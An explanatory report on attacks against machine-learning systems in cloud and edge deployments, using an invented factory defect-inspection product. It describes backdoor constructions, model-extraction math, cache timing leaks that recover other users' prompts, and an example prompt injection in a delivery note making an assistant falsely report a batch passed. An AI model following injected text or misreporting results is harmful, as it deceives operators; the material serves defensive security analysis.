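# Security risks of machine-learning attacks on cloud and edge AI software

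## How machine learning is built into cloud and edge software

In machine learning, a developer fits a program, called a model, to examples instead of writing out every rule. The model's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, the weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the model's answers match the examples well enough. Inference means running the finished model on a new input to get an output. In the cloud, a provider runs the model in a data centre and answers requests over a network, often for many customers at once. At the edge, the model runs on the device where the data originates, such as a phone, camera, vehicle computer or sensor. Many products run inference in both places.

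An attacker can target a cloud or edge AI product's model, the code that loads and serves it, or the hardware it runs on. The product's attack surface includes every place where an attacker can insert data, read data or change something. How much an attack matters depends on what the attacker must already have, what the software loses if the attack works, and whether anyone has seen it outside a laboratory.

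### One product, from training to update

Take a factory that makes metal parts and buys a camera system to catch the defective ones. The factory is invented, but the design is not. Tian and Yang (2025), in *SAEC*, built an inspection system in which a small, fast detector handles the easy images and a seven-billion-parameter model that takes in both pictures and text handles the rest. *AIVD* (2026) pairs the same two kinds of model. There is an open-source version too: KubeEdge's *Using Joint Inference Service in Helmet Detection Scenario* sets up the same split for video of workers who should be wearing safety helmets. (KubeEdge is a project for running one application across cloud and edge machines.)

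The vendor of the camera system starts with training data, in this case photographs of parts labelled good or defective. Smith and Ingram (2025) point out in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that most organisations find it hard and expensive to collect and label enough data, so they rely on public or commercial datasets. The vendor also downloads a model that somebody else has trained. The model comes from a model repository, which may be public, like Hugging Face, or private to a company. The vendor then trains the model further on its own photographs.

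Training produces a model file, which holds the weights and usually a description of how they fit together. The loader is the code that reads this file and rebuilds the model in memory. Some file formats can carry code that runs on loading, so opening a model file can be as risky as running an untrusted program. Model artifacts are the files that ship with a model, including the weights, the configuration, the loading code and any converted copies.

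At this point the detector is too big for a camera. Conversion rewrites it into a format that the camera's software can run, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, for example as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit floating-point number. The camera then runs the detector in an on-device runtime, a small inference program such as TensorFlow Lite or ONNX Runtime. This version differs slightly from the one the vendor trained, and it is untested unless the vendor tests again after conversion.

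The larger model runs in the cloud, on hardware the vendor rents. A doubtful frame first reaches the API gateway, which checks who is calling, enforces usage limits and records usage for billing. The gateway passes the frame to the serving engine, the software that loads the model and schedules requests to it. To save money, a serving engine may process requests from several customers in one batch. For language models, it also caches intermediate results so that it doesn't have to recompute the opening of a prompt it has already seen. The model runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which customers may also share.

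To decide which frames are doubtful, Tian and Yang first score each image for visual complexity using five measurements, including how varied its grey levels are and how many edges it contains. Images above a cut-off go to the cloud. The others stay on the local machine only if the small detector passes three confidence checks. Their "edge" machine had an eight-core server processor, so a real camera would have much less computing power. KubeEdge's helmet example sorts frames with two thresholds, both set at 0.9. In both systems, anyone who controls the scene in front of the camera can influence how much the vendor spends on cloud computing.

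In KubeEdge's *Using Incremental Learning Job in Helmet Detection Scenario*, the doubtful frames also become training data. People label the uploaded frames, and once the dataset holds more than 500 samples, the software trains a new model and evaluates it. If precision, the share of detections that are right, has risen by more than 0.1, the software deploys the new model. The device checks for a new model every 60 seconds and swaps it in without stopping. This route from the vendor to the device is the update channel. The example is a demonstration, and companies usually add more safeguards. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of the pipelines that firms use to build and release models, describes version control that lets a team roll back a bad model, and an approval gate that combines automated tests with human review.

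The last part is a language-model assistant. A shift supervisor might ask it why line 3 rejected so many parts overnight. The application builds a prompt from the vendor's standing instructions (the system prompt), the supervisor's question, and whatever documents a search finds, such as inspection logs, maintenance notes, or a supplier's delivery papers. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The assistant can also call tools, for instance to send a batch back for inspection or change a rejection threshold.

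### Who can attack it, and from where

A trust boundary is a line in a system across which one party should not have to trust the other. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) identifies five in a cloud language-model service: between the caller and the interface, between customers on the same machine, between the pieces of text inside a prompt, between customer and provider, and between the provider and its suppliers. An edge device, such as a camera on a factory wall, adds a sixth at its casing. These boundaries define six types of attacker.

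A remote user has only a login or an API key. They can change only their own requests and can see only the answers, the response times, and sometimes the model's scores for alternative answers. If the provider lets customers train the model further on their own data, a remote user can also upload training examples, which puts them in a much stronger position to attack the model.

Another customer on the same hardware cannot read the factory's frames or prompts directly, but can measure how long their own requests take. If a response comes back unusually fast, the shared cache may already hold the request's opening text because someone else sent it. A side channel leaks information through timing, power use, radiation or packet size instead of through the output. Zhou and colleagues also count someone watching the network as a side-channel attacker, since packet sizes can reveal information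 even when the traffic is encrypted.

Some people never log in but control part of the model's input. For the assistant, this could be whoever wrote the delivery note, and for the camera it is anyone who can put an object in front of it. They ordinarily can't read the model's output, unless they can trick the assistant into sending text somewhere they can see.

An upstream supplier provides a dataset, a pretrained model or a software library. A malicious supplier can tamper with these before the vendor writes any code. Suppliers don't normally see the factory's data, but code hidden in a library or model file runs with all the permissions of the program that loaded it.

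A person holding the device might be a maintenance contractor, a thief, or a rival who bought a camera. They can try to read its storage and memory, measure its power use, show it as many images as they like, or replace its software. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, add that edge devices often have weak hardware isolation and get few patches. They also identify gateways, the local boxes that collect traffic from many devices, as attractive targets. The vendor's own customer holds the cameras, and so is well placed to copy the detector.

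The service provider sees every prompt, frame and answer that its machines process unencrypted, and it chooses what to run. Zhou and colleagues define what the service should provide to the customer. For every input *x*, it should keep *D*(*S*(*x*), *M*\*(*x*)) ≤ ε, where *S*(*x*) is the probability distribution of answers the service gives, *M*\*(*x*) is the distribution the contracted model would give, *D* is an agreed measure of the distance between them, and ε is a small allowance for harmless numerical differences. The bill should also equal the published price for the tokens (word fragments) the service used. Swapping in a cheaper model breaks the first condition, and overcounting tokens breaks the second. A customer who sees only individual answers can detect neither. Some hardware can sign a statement of which software it is running (attestation), but a customer can use this only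 if the provider enables it.

One person can hold several of these positions. Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model fully, a black-box attacker has little more than the ability to send queries, and many fall in between. An adaptive attack assumes full knowledge of the defence as well.

### What the attacks do

The standard vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

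An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model produce the wrong output. On a factory line, a printed sticker might make a cracked part pass inspection. The attacker needs to control the input and is more likely to succeed if they know the model's weights.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker changes the training data or the training updates so that the resulting model misbehaves. Outsiders could try this on the camera system because doubtful frames become training data, though the people who label the frames make it harder. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack clean-label poisoning when the attacker has no control over the labels. Some products can train without uploading the data. KubeEdge's *Sedna*, the toolkit behind the helmet examples, also supports federated learning, in which devices train locally and send only parameters for the cloud to combine.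 A hijacked camera could then submit a bad update directly.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small yellow mark on the part. Attackers can plant one by poisoning, and a supplier can do so by tampering with the weights or the training code. The detector works correctly when the mark is absent, so a release test that checks only overall precision, like the one in the helmet example, could miss the backdoor.

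Model extraction is copying a model without permission. Vassilev and colleagues define it as recovering details of the model's architecture or parameters. Many researchers also include copying the model's behaviour, which an attacker does by collecting its outputs and training an imitation on them. The broader definition is more useful to the vendor, because both kinds of copying result in the loss of the product.

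Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. This is a serious concern for hospital records, because a patient's presence in the dataset may itself reveal a diagnosis. Photographs of brackets carry little risk unless a bracket belongs to an unannounced product.

The assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone puts text into data that a language model reads and the model treats it as an instruction. For example, someone could add a line to a delivery note telling the assistant to report that the batch passed. The injection is direct if the user types the text and indirect if the text arrives inside a document or web page. According to Zhou and colleagues, the underlying problem is that the system prompt, question and documents all reach the model as tokens in one sequence, and current models have no point at which to enforce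 a difference in priority between them.

Resource exhaustion means sending inputs that take far more computation to process than they should, such as a request that keeps the model generating text until it hits a length limit. This slows the service down or raises the bill, which the application's developer may well have to pay instead of the attacker.

### What the model has learned, and the software around it

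All of these attacks exploit, at least in part, the way a model learns from data or responds to it. But a model is also a file that a program opens on a computer with an operating system and a network connection, and people have been attacking such systems for decades. Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, leaving attacks on the platform to ordinary cybersecurity. Smith and Ingram focus mostly on the platform. They argue that an attacker who already has access to the computer will often find an ordinary cyberattack more practical than a mathematical one.

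Suppose a dishonest supplier wants cracked parts to pass inspection. They could design a sticker that fools the detector, or steal an engineer's password and replace the model file on the camera. Either attack lets cracked parts into the factory, but the two need different fixes. The vendor could deal with the stolen password within days by changing it and adding a signature check on model files. There is no patch for the sticker, but the vendor can retrain the model or add a second check, and then has to test whether a different sticker gets through.

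A workable way to distinguish attacks on the model from attacks on the surrounding software is to ask whether the attack would still succeed if an ordinary program replaced the model. Copying the weights out of a camera's storage would, since it is file theft, so it counts as an attack on the software. Training an imitation on the model's answers depends on what the model has learned, so it counts as an attack on the model. A few attacks involve both. Prompt injection works because of how language models treat text, but the damage depends on which tools a developer has connected to the assistant and what permissions those tools have. Quantisation is a routine software step, but researchers have used the rounding it introduces to trigger a backdoor.

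### How cloud and edge differ

| | Cloud service | Edge device |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The provider, on its own machines; the customer sees only answers | Everyone who has a device, usually as a compressed copy |
| Who can touch the hardware | The provider's staff; other customers share it remotely | The owner, installers, passers-by, thieves |
| How fast a fix arrives | As soon as the provider replaces the model or code behind the interface | When each device next connects, downloads the update and installs it |
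| What monitoring is possible | The provider can log every request and block suspicious callers | Only what the device records and sends back; nothing from a stolen one |

The table describes the usual arrangement, but banks and hospitals sometimes have the cloud model run in an environment they control or audit, which changes the first two rows. Update speed at the edge depends heavily on upkeep. The helmet in the example checks for updates every minute, but a camera with an unreliable connection may run an old model for months.

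Researchers disagree about whether cloud or edge software is safer, but they have different systems in mind. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, write that running a model locally reduces exposure to network attacks and narrows the attack surface to the device. They consider a finished model that runs without contacting the cloud. Dang and colleagues consider devices that take part in training, and write that spreading learning across devices widens the attack surface. The factory system gets little of the benefit that Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe, because its cameras hold copies of the weights, send frames out, feed the training set and accept updates.

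### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical proof of security applies only to systems that meet its assumptions, but for those systems it covers every case, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Cryptographers often have such proofs, but machine-learning engineers mostly don't. Vassilev and colleagues report that no information-theoretic security proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms, and that some of the proofs researchers do have set limits on what defences can achieve. So the main evidence for most defences in use is that they seemed to work in tests.

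Experiments can establish that an attack is possible given a certain kind of access, so the first thing to check is what access the researchers assumed. They often assume full knowledge of the model, which is the right way to find the worst case but a poor guide to what a stranger with an API key can do. Smith and Ingram warn that attacks from academic papers may fail in real-world conditions. Tests of defences, by contrast, tend to understate the risk, because a defence that stops earlier attacks may fail against the first one designed to get around it.

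Scans of deployed systems or published model files count how many have a known flaw. They measure exposure, so a scan that finds ten thousand open servers doesn't show how many have been broken into. Scans also miss any flaw that the scanner's developers didn't know to look for. Incident reports record real attacks, but only those that victims notice and are willing to admit. A competent backdoor is harder to notice than a break-in that leaves logs and angry customers, because the model still seems fine. A shortage of backdoor incidents could therefore mean that nobody plants them or that nobody finds them.

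Surveys of practitioners record what people believe and what they claim to do, which may not match what their systems do. Surveys of research papers show which topics researchers have studied, but attackers have no reason to focus on the same ones. Zhou and colleagues caution that the percentages from their count of 120 studies describe only that collection.

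## What can be proved about copying, robustness and hidden backdoors

Researchers have proved results about four of the attacks the factory's software faces: copying a model through its answers, fooling a classifier with an altered image, finding out whether a record was in the training data, and hiding a backdoor. The results on copying have led large providers to change what their services return.

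### Solving for a small model

A logistic regression is about the easiest model to copy. It multiplies each of *d* input features by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias) to get a total *t*, and turns the total into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)). An attacker who sees *p* can recover the total, which is the log-odds, *t* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Each query therefore gives one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns, the weights and the bias, and *d* + 1 independent queries are enough to solve for all of them.

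Suppose a service scores parts with a logistic regression model that takes two measurements and has hidden weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. A customer sends the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and gets back 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378, which convert to log-odds of 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. The first value is the bias, because both measurements are zero. Subtracting it from the other two gives the weights, 2 and −1. The customer can now calculate the score for any input, such as 0.818 for (1, 1), without paying for another query.

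Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that this worked on commercial services, using models they had trained themselves. Copying their two-class regressions took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than $0.10 at Google's prices. The number of queries does not depend on the size of the training set, so even if a vendor spent years collecting a million labelled examples, copying the model would still take only *d* + 1 queries.

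Small neural networks can also be copied, though their equations are not linear and the attacker has to fit a solution numerically. For a network with 2,225 unknowns, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. A copy can also expose the training data. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face-recognition model with 41,216 queries and then reconstructed recognisable faces of all 40 people in its training set. Reconstructing the faces through the interface, without copying the model first, would have taken about 800,000 queries.

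A service can remove the easy equations by returning only the label, but the same team still made close copies of several kinds of model from labels alone, using up to 100 times more queries. Whether label-only copying works on deep networks is still unsettled. Much of the research concerns networks of ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network is linear in patches, and an attacker can work out the weights from where the patches meet. A Eurocrypt 2025 paper reported that labels alone were enough to do this in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows manageably with the size of the network. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found a gap in this result. A single unit that is almost always on can block the attack until the attacker finds an input that switches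 it off, and finding one gets exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. They propose a method that works across layers to get round this.

Experiments lag far behind the theory. In the working draft *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild networks from labels, but gave the attack privileged access to gradients, internal activations and even the victim's weights. Even so, the copies of two small image classifiers agreed with the originals only 56% and 58% of the time. On the two smallest synthetic networks, agreement ranged from 98.9% to 99.9%, but that doesn't prove the weights match, because different weights can produce identical labels. For example, reordering the hidden units rearranges the weights without changing the network's output.

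So a vendor who sells probability scores from a small model should assume that any customer can copy the model. The factory's detector is a deeper model and returns less information, and the proofs don't establish how safe it is. They also barely cover training an imitation on a model's answers, which companies have reported on a large scale.

### Reading a language model's last layer

Language models are far too big and irregular to solve this way, but their last layer has a weakness. Just before outputting a token, the model computes a hidden vector of *h* numbers. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix with one row per token, producing a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens while *h* is only a few thousand, so the scores can't all vary independently.

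Take a toy model with five tokens and a hidden size of two. The rows of its last layer are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 1), and three prompts happen to produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0). The attacker sees none of this, only the scores:

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 10 |
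| E | 1 | −2 | −5 |

Every entry in the last column is twice the entry for prompt 2 minus the entry for prompt 1. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns, so the number of independent columns, which is the rank of the matrix, stays at two, the hidden size. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) proved that the rank equals the hidden size for any model with this kind of last layer, provided that the prompts are varied enough and the layer has full rank. Rounding errors blur the rank in practice, so they look for a sharp drop in the matrix's singular values. This gave a result within one of the true size for five of six open models whose sizes were known. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which came out at 757 instead of 768 because it uses only 757 dimensions.

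No commercial service that they knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the top five tokens, and it let callers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose, a setting called logit bias. A large bias pushes four chosen tokens into the top five beside the token that was already highest. Subtracting the bias then gives their true scores relative to that token, and the attacker moves on to the next four. OpenAI gave permission for the test and confirmed the results. The costs were:

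| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost to find the size | Cost to recover the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The often-quoted figure of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo is for the instruct version. The chat version would have cost four times as much, and the researchers didn't extract the layer from either.

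OpenAI asked them not to publish the two missing sizes, but another team had found the same weakness independently. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024) collected nearly 6,000 responses from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, because designers often choose powers of two and corrupted responses would push the estimate up. The measurement itself supports only an upper limit of about 4,650.

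Most of the model stays hidden, and the attack recovers even the last layer only up to an unknown *h* × *h* transformation. In the toy example, the attacker could take the first two columns of the table as the layer, adjust the hidden vectors to match, and be unable to distinguish the result from the true layer with any query. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers below and no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last layer.

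*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses the fact that most language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length, which confines the scores to a high-dimensional ellipse. Fitting that ellipse would reveal more of the last layer, but the paper estimates that the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $16 million for a hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo prices. The computation also grows with the sixth power of the hidden size, and by the paper's rough extrapolation it would take thousands of years for the largest model.

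A more ambitious theorem, in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), covers the whole model. It uses a table with prompts as rows and possible continuations as columns. If a low-rank table approximates the real one well enough, an algorithm can learn to imitate the entire model in polynomial time from its scores. The theorem needs the approximation error to shrink like a high power of 1/rank, but the error measured on a real model shrank like the 0.1 power. At that rate, halving the error takes about a thousand times the rank. A simplified version of the algorithm did learn to produce roughly readable children's stories from an eight-million-parameter model, but copying a commercial model this way is not currently practical.

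OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after the 2024 disclosure. Blocking requests that combine log-probabilities with logit bias makes the attack about ten times more expensive. Hiding log-probabilities altogether doesn't stop it, because an attacker can adjust a token's bias until it just becomes the top choice, then work out its score from that bias. Removing logit bias would stop the attack, as far as anyone knows, but customers use it to block words and control output. Finlayson and colleagues report that by October 2025 OpenAI was the only major provider still offering log-probabilities, and only for a few models.

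These restrictions also make it harder for customers to check whether a provider has quietly swapped or retrained a model, since the same hidden structure identifies the model to anyone with full scores. Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that this benefit outweighs the harm and that providers needn't close the leak. They have a good case, since a thief gains little from the last layer.

### A guaranteed radius for image classifiers

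Randomised smoothing is a provable defence against adversarial examples. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the standard proof. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

Call the standard deviation of the noise σ, and suppose the underlying classifier answers "defective" on a fraction *p* of the noisy copies. An attacker now alters the image by a distance *r*, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The noisy copies form the same bell-shaped cloud as before, with its centre moved by *r*. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the shift does most damage if the classifier's boundary is a flat plane at right angles to it. In that worst case only the position along the line of the shift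 matters, and the problem comes down to a single bell curve. The plane lies σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*) from the original image, where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction *p* of the area to its left. "Defective" keeps its majority until the centre crosses the plane, so no change smaller than this can alter the answer:

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

If the noise is 0.5 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1) and *p* is at least 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it also covers a model quantised for a camera, as long as the vendor measures *p* on the quantised version.

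A radius of 0.64 is small. A change of that size, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each colour value by less than half of one brightness level out of 255. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each colour value by 0.5 has a size of about 17, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Even within the radius, the guarantee means only that the classifier's answer stays the same, so if the answer was wrong for the clean image, it stays wrong.

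The other difficulty is the number of inferences. The software has to estimate *p* by sampling. To be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.9, it needs 66 noisy copies even if they all get the same answer, because 0.9 multiplied by itself 66 times is just under 0.001. Larger radii need far more, and Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image. If a camera's detector takes 20 milliseconds per frame, 66 copies take 1.3 seconds and 100,000 take over half an hour. A data centre can run the copies in parallel, but a small camera has neither the processors nor the power. The factory could smooth only the doubtful frames that it sends to the cloud, but an image that makes the small detector confidently wrong would never be sent.

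Later work has improved accuracy but still requires repeated inferences. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put a ready-made noise-removing model in front of an ordinary classifier and certified 71% accuracy on the ImageNet photograph collection for changes of size up to 0.5. This adds a second large model to each inference. Text is harder still because there is no direct equivalent of adding a little noise to a word. *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey of Attacks, Defenses, and Standards* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) lists certified robustness for language among the field's critical gaps.

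### A cap on membership inference

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the model. Two datasets might be identical except that one contains a particular patient's record. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible models, the probability of producing a model in that set from one dataset is at most e^ε times the probability from the other, plus δ. The parameter ε measures the privacy loss, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure.

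The cap on membership inference follows in one step. An attacker examines the model and either says "this patient was in the data" or doesn't. Take the set of models that would make the attacker say yes. Its probability when the patient was in the data is the true-positive rate, and its probability when the patient wasn't is the false-positive rate. So:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

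At ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the attacker can identify at most about 2.7% of real members, ignoring δ. Suppose they test 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the data. They will falsely accuse about 99 people and correctly identify fewer than three, so an accusation is weak evidence that someone was in the data.

At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the same 1% rate of false accusations gives a limit of 2,981%, which is meaningless because no rate can exceed 100%. Applying the definition the other way round gives a limit of 99.97%, which is hardly better. At ε = 8, the guarantee is useful only against an attacker who makes very few false accusations. At a rate of one in 100,000, the cap is about 3%. A real attack may succeed far less often than the cap allows, but the evidence for that comes from experiments, not the proof.

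The usual training method limits each example's influence on every update and then adds random noise, which reduces accuracy. Google's VaultGemma (2025), a language model with a billion parameters, illustrates the current trade-off. Google trained it from scratch with ε at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which caps an attacker's true-positive rate at about 7.4% when the false-positive rate is 1%. Google judged it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

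The choice of unit matters a lot. If the guarantee covers one scan and a patient has ten scans in the data, ε for that patient is ten times as large. The guarantee doesn't depend on what the attacker can see. It holds even if a thief extracts the weights from a device, and it also covers any copy or compressed version made from the model, which makes it unusually well suited to edge devices. It doesn't protect the weights themselves or anything that users later type into the model.

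A vendor can also implement differential privacy incorrectly. Attacking the model can sometimes reveal the error, but a failed attack doesn't confirm the vendor's claimed ε. If an attack reliably identifies 5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, the true ε must be at least 1.6 (the natural logarithm of 5, with δ negligible), even if the vendor claims a lower value.

### Why inspection can't rule out a backdoor

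Suppose the factory's vendor buys a finished detector and wants to check it for a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can do this in general.

One backdoor construction works with any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The dishonest supplier adds a check that flips the model's answer if certain bits of the input form a valid signature on the rest. In an image, the signature could sit in the faintest bit of a few hundred pixels, where nobody would see it. Without the key, a tester has almost no chance of finding an input on which the tampered model differs from the original. With signatures of ordinary strength, guessing a billion images a second for a century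 would have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of success. The backdoor is undetectable only to people who query the model, because someone who reads the code could spot the signature check.

The other construction remains undetectable even to someone who inspects all the weights and training data, but the proof covers a simpler kind of model. In random Fourier features, the developer draws random vectors, computes a cosine from each vector and the input, and learns only how to weight the cosines. The dishonest supplier draws the vectors so that adding one secret pattern to any input shifts the angle in every cosine by half a turn. Every cosine then changes sign, so 0.81 becomes −0.81, and the weighted total flips from "defective" to "good". Distinguishing these vectors from the ones an honest supplier would draw would require solving continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers have linked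 to hard lattice problems. The paper gives a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, under a different hardness assumption.

Modern detectors are much deeper than either of these models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to deep networks, but only where the supplier obfuscates the model with a powerful cryptographic tool that remains impractical. The theorems mean that a clean scan can't certify a model from a supplier the vendor distrusts. They don't show that every real backdoor is undetectable, and a scanner may well catch a clumsy one. Signing the model file doesn't solve the problem, because a signature verifies who supplied the file, not how the model behaves.

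The most promising reply is to remove any backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that this is sometimes possible. Suppose the correct answer to an input *x* is 3*x*, and a tampered model gives it everywhere except at 7, where it returns 0. To get the answer for 7, the user picks a random number, say 2, asks the model about 9 and 2, gets 27 and 6, and subtracts to get the correct answer, 21. Each question looks random on its own, so it is unlikely to hit the trigger, and repeating the process with other random numbers guards against the occasional one that does.

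The method works only if the true answers have a simple structure, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Whether a photograph shows a cracked bracket has no such structure, so the factory can't use the method. Smoothing offers narrower protection. Its guarantee holds for any underlying classifier, including a tampered one, so a trigger smaller than the certified radius can't change the answer, but a yellow mark on the part is far larger than that. For a detector like this one, the safest course is for the vendor to do its own training, with its own random numbers and data it has reason to trust.

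## Experiments on cloud model services

An outsider who attacks a cloud model service typically has an account, can time the service's responses, and sometimes controls text that the model will read. Researchers have tested how much damage each of these allows. They nearly always attacked their own accounts, so the experiments show that an attack can work on a service but not that criminals use it.

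### How a shared cache leaks a prompt

Before a language model answers, it computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token in the prompt. It uses these while generating the answer, so the serving engine keeps them in an area of memory called the KV cache. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin with the same 2,000 tokens produce the same keys and values for those tokens.

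Prefix caching saves work by reusing the keys and values from earlier prompts. Suppose the factory's assistant sends a 5,000-token prompt to an engine that reads 10,000 tokens a second. The engine needs half a second before it can start answering, and it keeps the keys and values. If another prompt starts with the same 4,750 tokens, the engine only has to read the last 250, which takes 0.025 seconds. Real savings are smaller but still easy to see. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) ran a seven-billion-parameter model on a data-centre GPU and found that the first token of the answer arrived in 22% of the usual time when the prompt was cached.

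If all customers share one cache, anyone can send the second prompt. A rival with a suspected leak of the factory's system prompt can send it and time the reply. A fast reply means somebody sent the same text recently. The match must be exact from the first token onwards, and the rival can't tell which customer sent the text.

A single fast reply is weak evidence of a cache hit, because network delays vary. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore compared 250 response times for hits with 250 for misses. To produce misses, they sent fresh prompts of 5,000 random letters. To produce hits, they sent a random prompt from a "victim" account, then one with the same first 95% from an "attacker" account. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between the two sets in the share of replies received by any given time.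 If 70% of the hits but only 20% of the misses arrive within 0.4 seconds, the gap at that point is 0.5. The team allowed a false-alarm probability of one in 100 million, which requires a gap of about 0.27 with 250 timings in each set.

Researchers timed responses from 17 providers in September and October 2024 to detect prompt caching, at a cost of under $10 per test. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of those shared a cache across all users. OpenAI was among the seven because of one of its embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search. Its chat model shared cached prompts only within a customer's organisation, as its documentation said. The timing also showed that the embedding model reads text only from left to right, which OpenAI had not published. After the researchers reported the results, at least five providers made changes, and OpenAI fixed the embedding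 model.

A negative result from this test isn't conclusive. DeepSeek caches prompts and says so in its replies, but the timings showed no difference.

### Recovering text the attacker doesn't know

Confirming a guess about another user's prompt is much easier than recovering an unknown one. In principle, an attacker who knows how a prompt begins can recover the rest by trying every likely next token, keeping the one that is in the cache, and repeating. Gu and colleagues couldn't make this work on real services. One extra cached token changes the timing too little to measure reliably, and a single mistake ruins every later guess. Repeating the measurement doesn't help much, because sending a guess puts it in the cache.

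PromptPeek, an attack presented by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *I Know What You Asked*, infers another user's prompt from the order of replies rather than their timing. SGLang, a popular open-source serving engine, could serve the waiting requests with the most cached tokens first. A correct guess at the next token matches one more cached token than a wrong guess, so its reply arrives earlier. The attacker runs a second language model on their own machine to suggest likely next tokens.

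With no prior knowledge, PromptPeek recovered at least part of 95% of the prompts and on average 81% of their length. When the attacker knew the template and sought only the user's input, both figures rose to 99%. One template asked for the user's gender, age, weight and height, and PromptPeek recovered all four with 60 requests. Rare words took far more requests. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, recovering the token "Frank" took 4,093 requests without background knowledge and 24 with it.

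Wu and colleagues tested their attack on one GPU in a laboratory. In a public cloud, an attacker's request may go to a different machine from the victim's, a problem they left for later work. The attack also recovered less text once more than about 200 simulated users shared the GPU, because the engine discarded old cache entries sooner.

Traffic also weakens the timing signal. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured this effect on a live server running vLLM, another open-source engine. With only the ordinary users present, the server answered a cached prompt faster than an uncached one in 79% of paired trials. When two programs began sending extra requests, this fell to 63%, where chance would give 50%. A majority vote over nine independent pairs would raise 63% to about 80%, but a real attacker seldom gets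 nine clean measurements of the same text. The experiment covers few machines, and two trials on SGLang were inconclusive. Abu Bakar doesn't recommend heavy traffic as a defence, and traffic on a busy server may drop at night.

### The same leak through a relay

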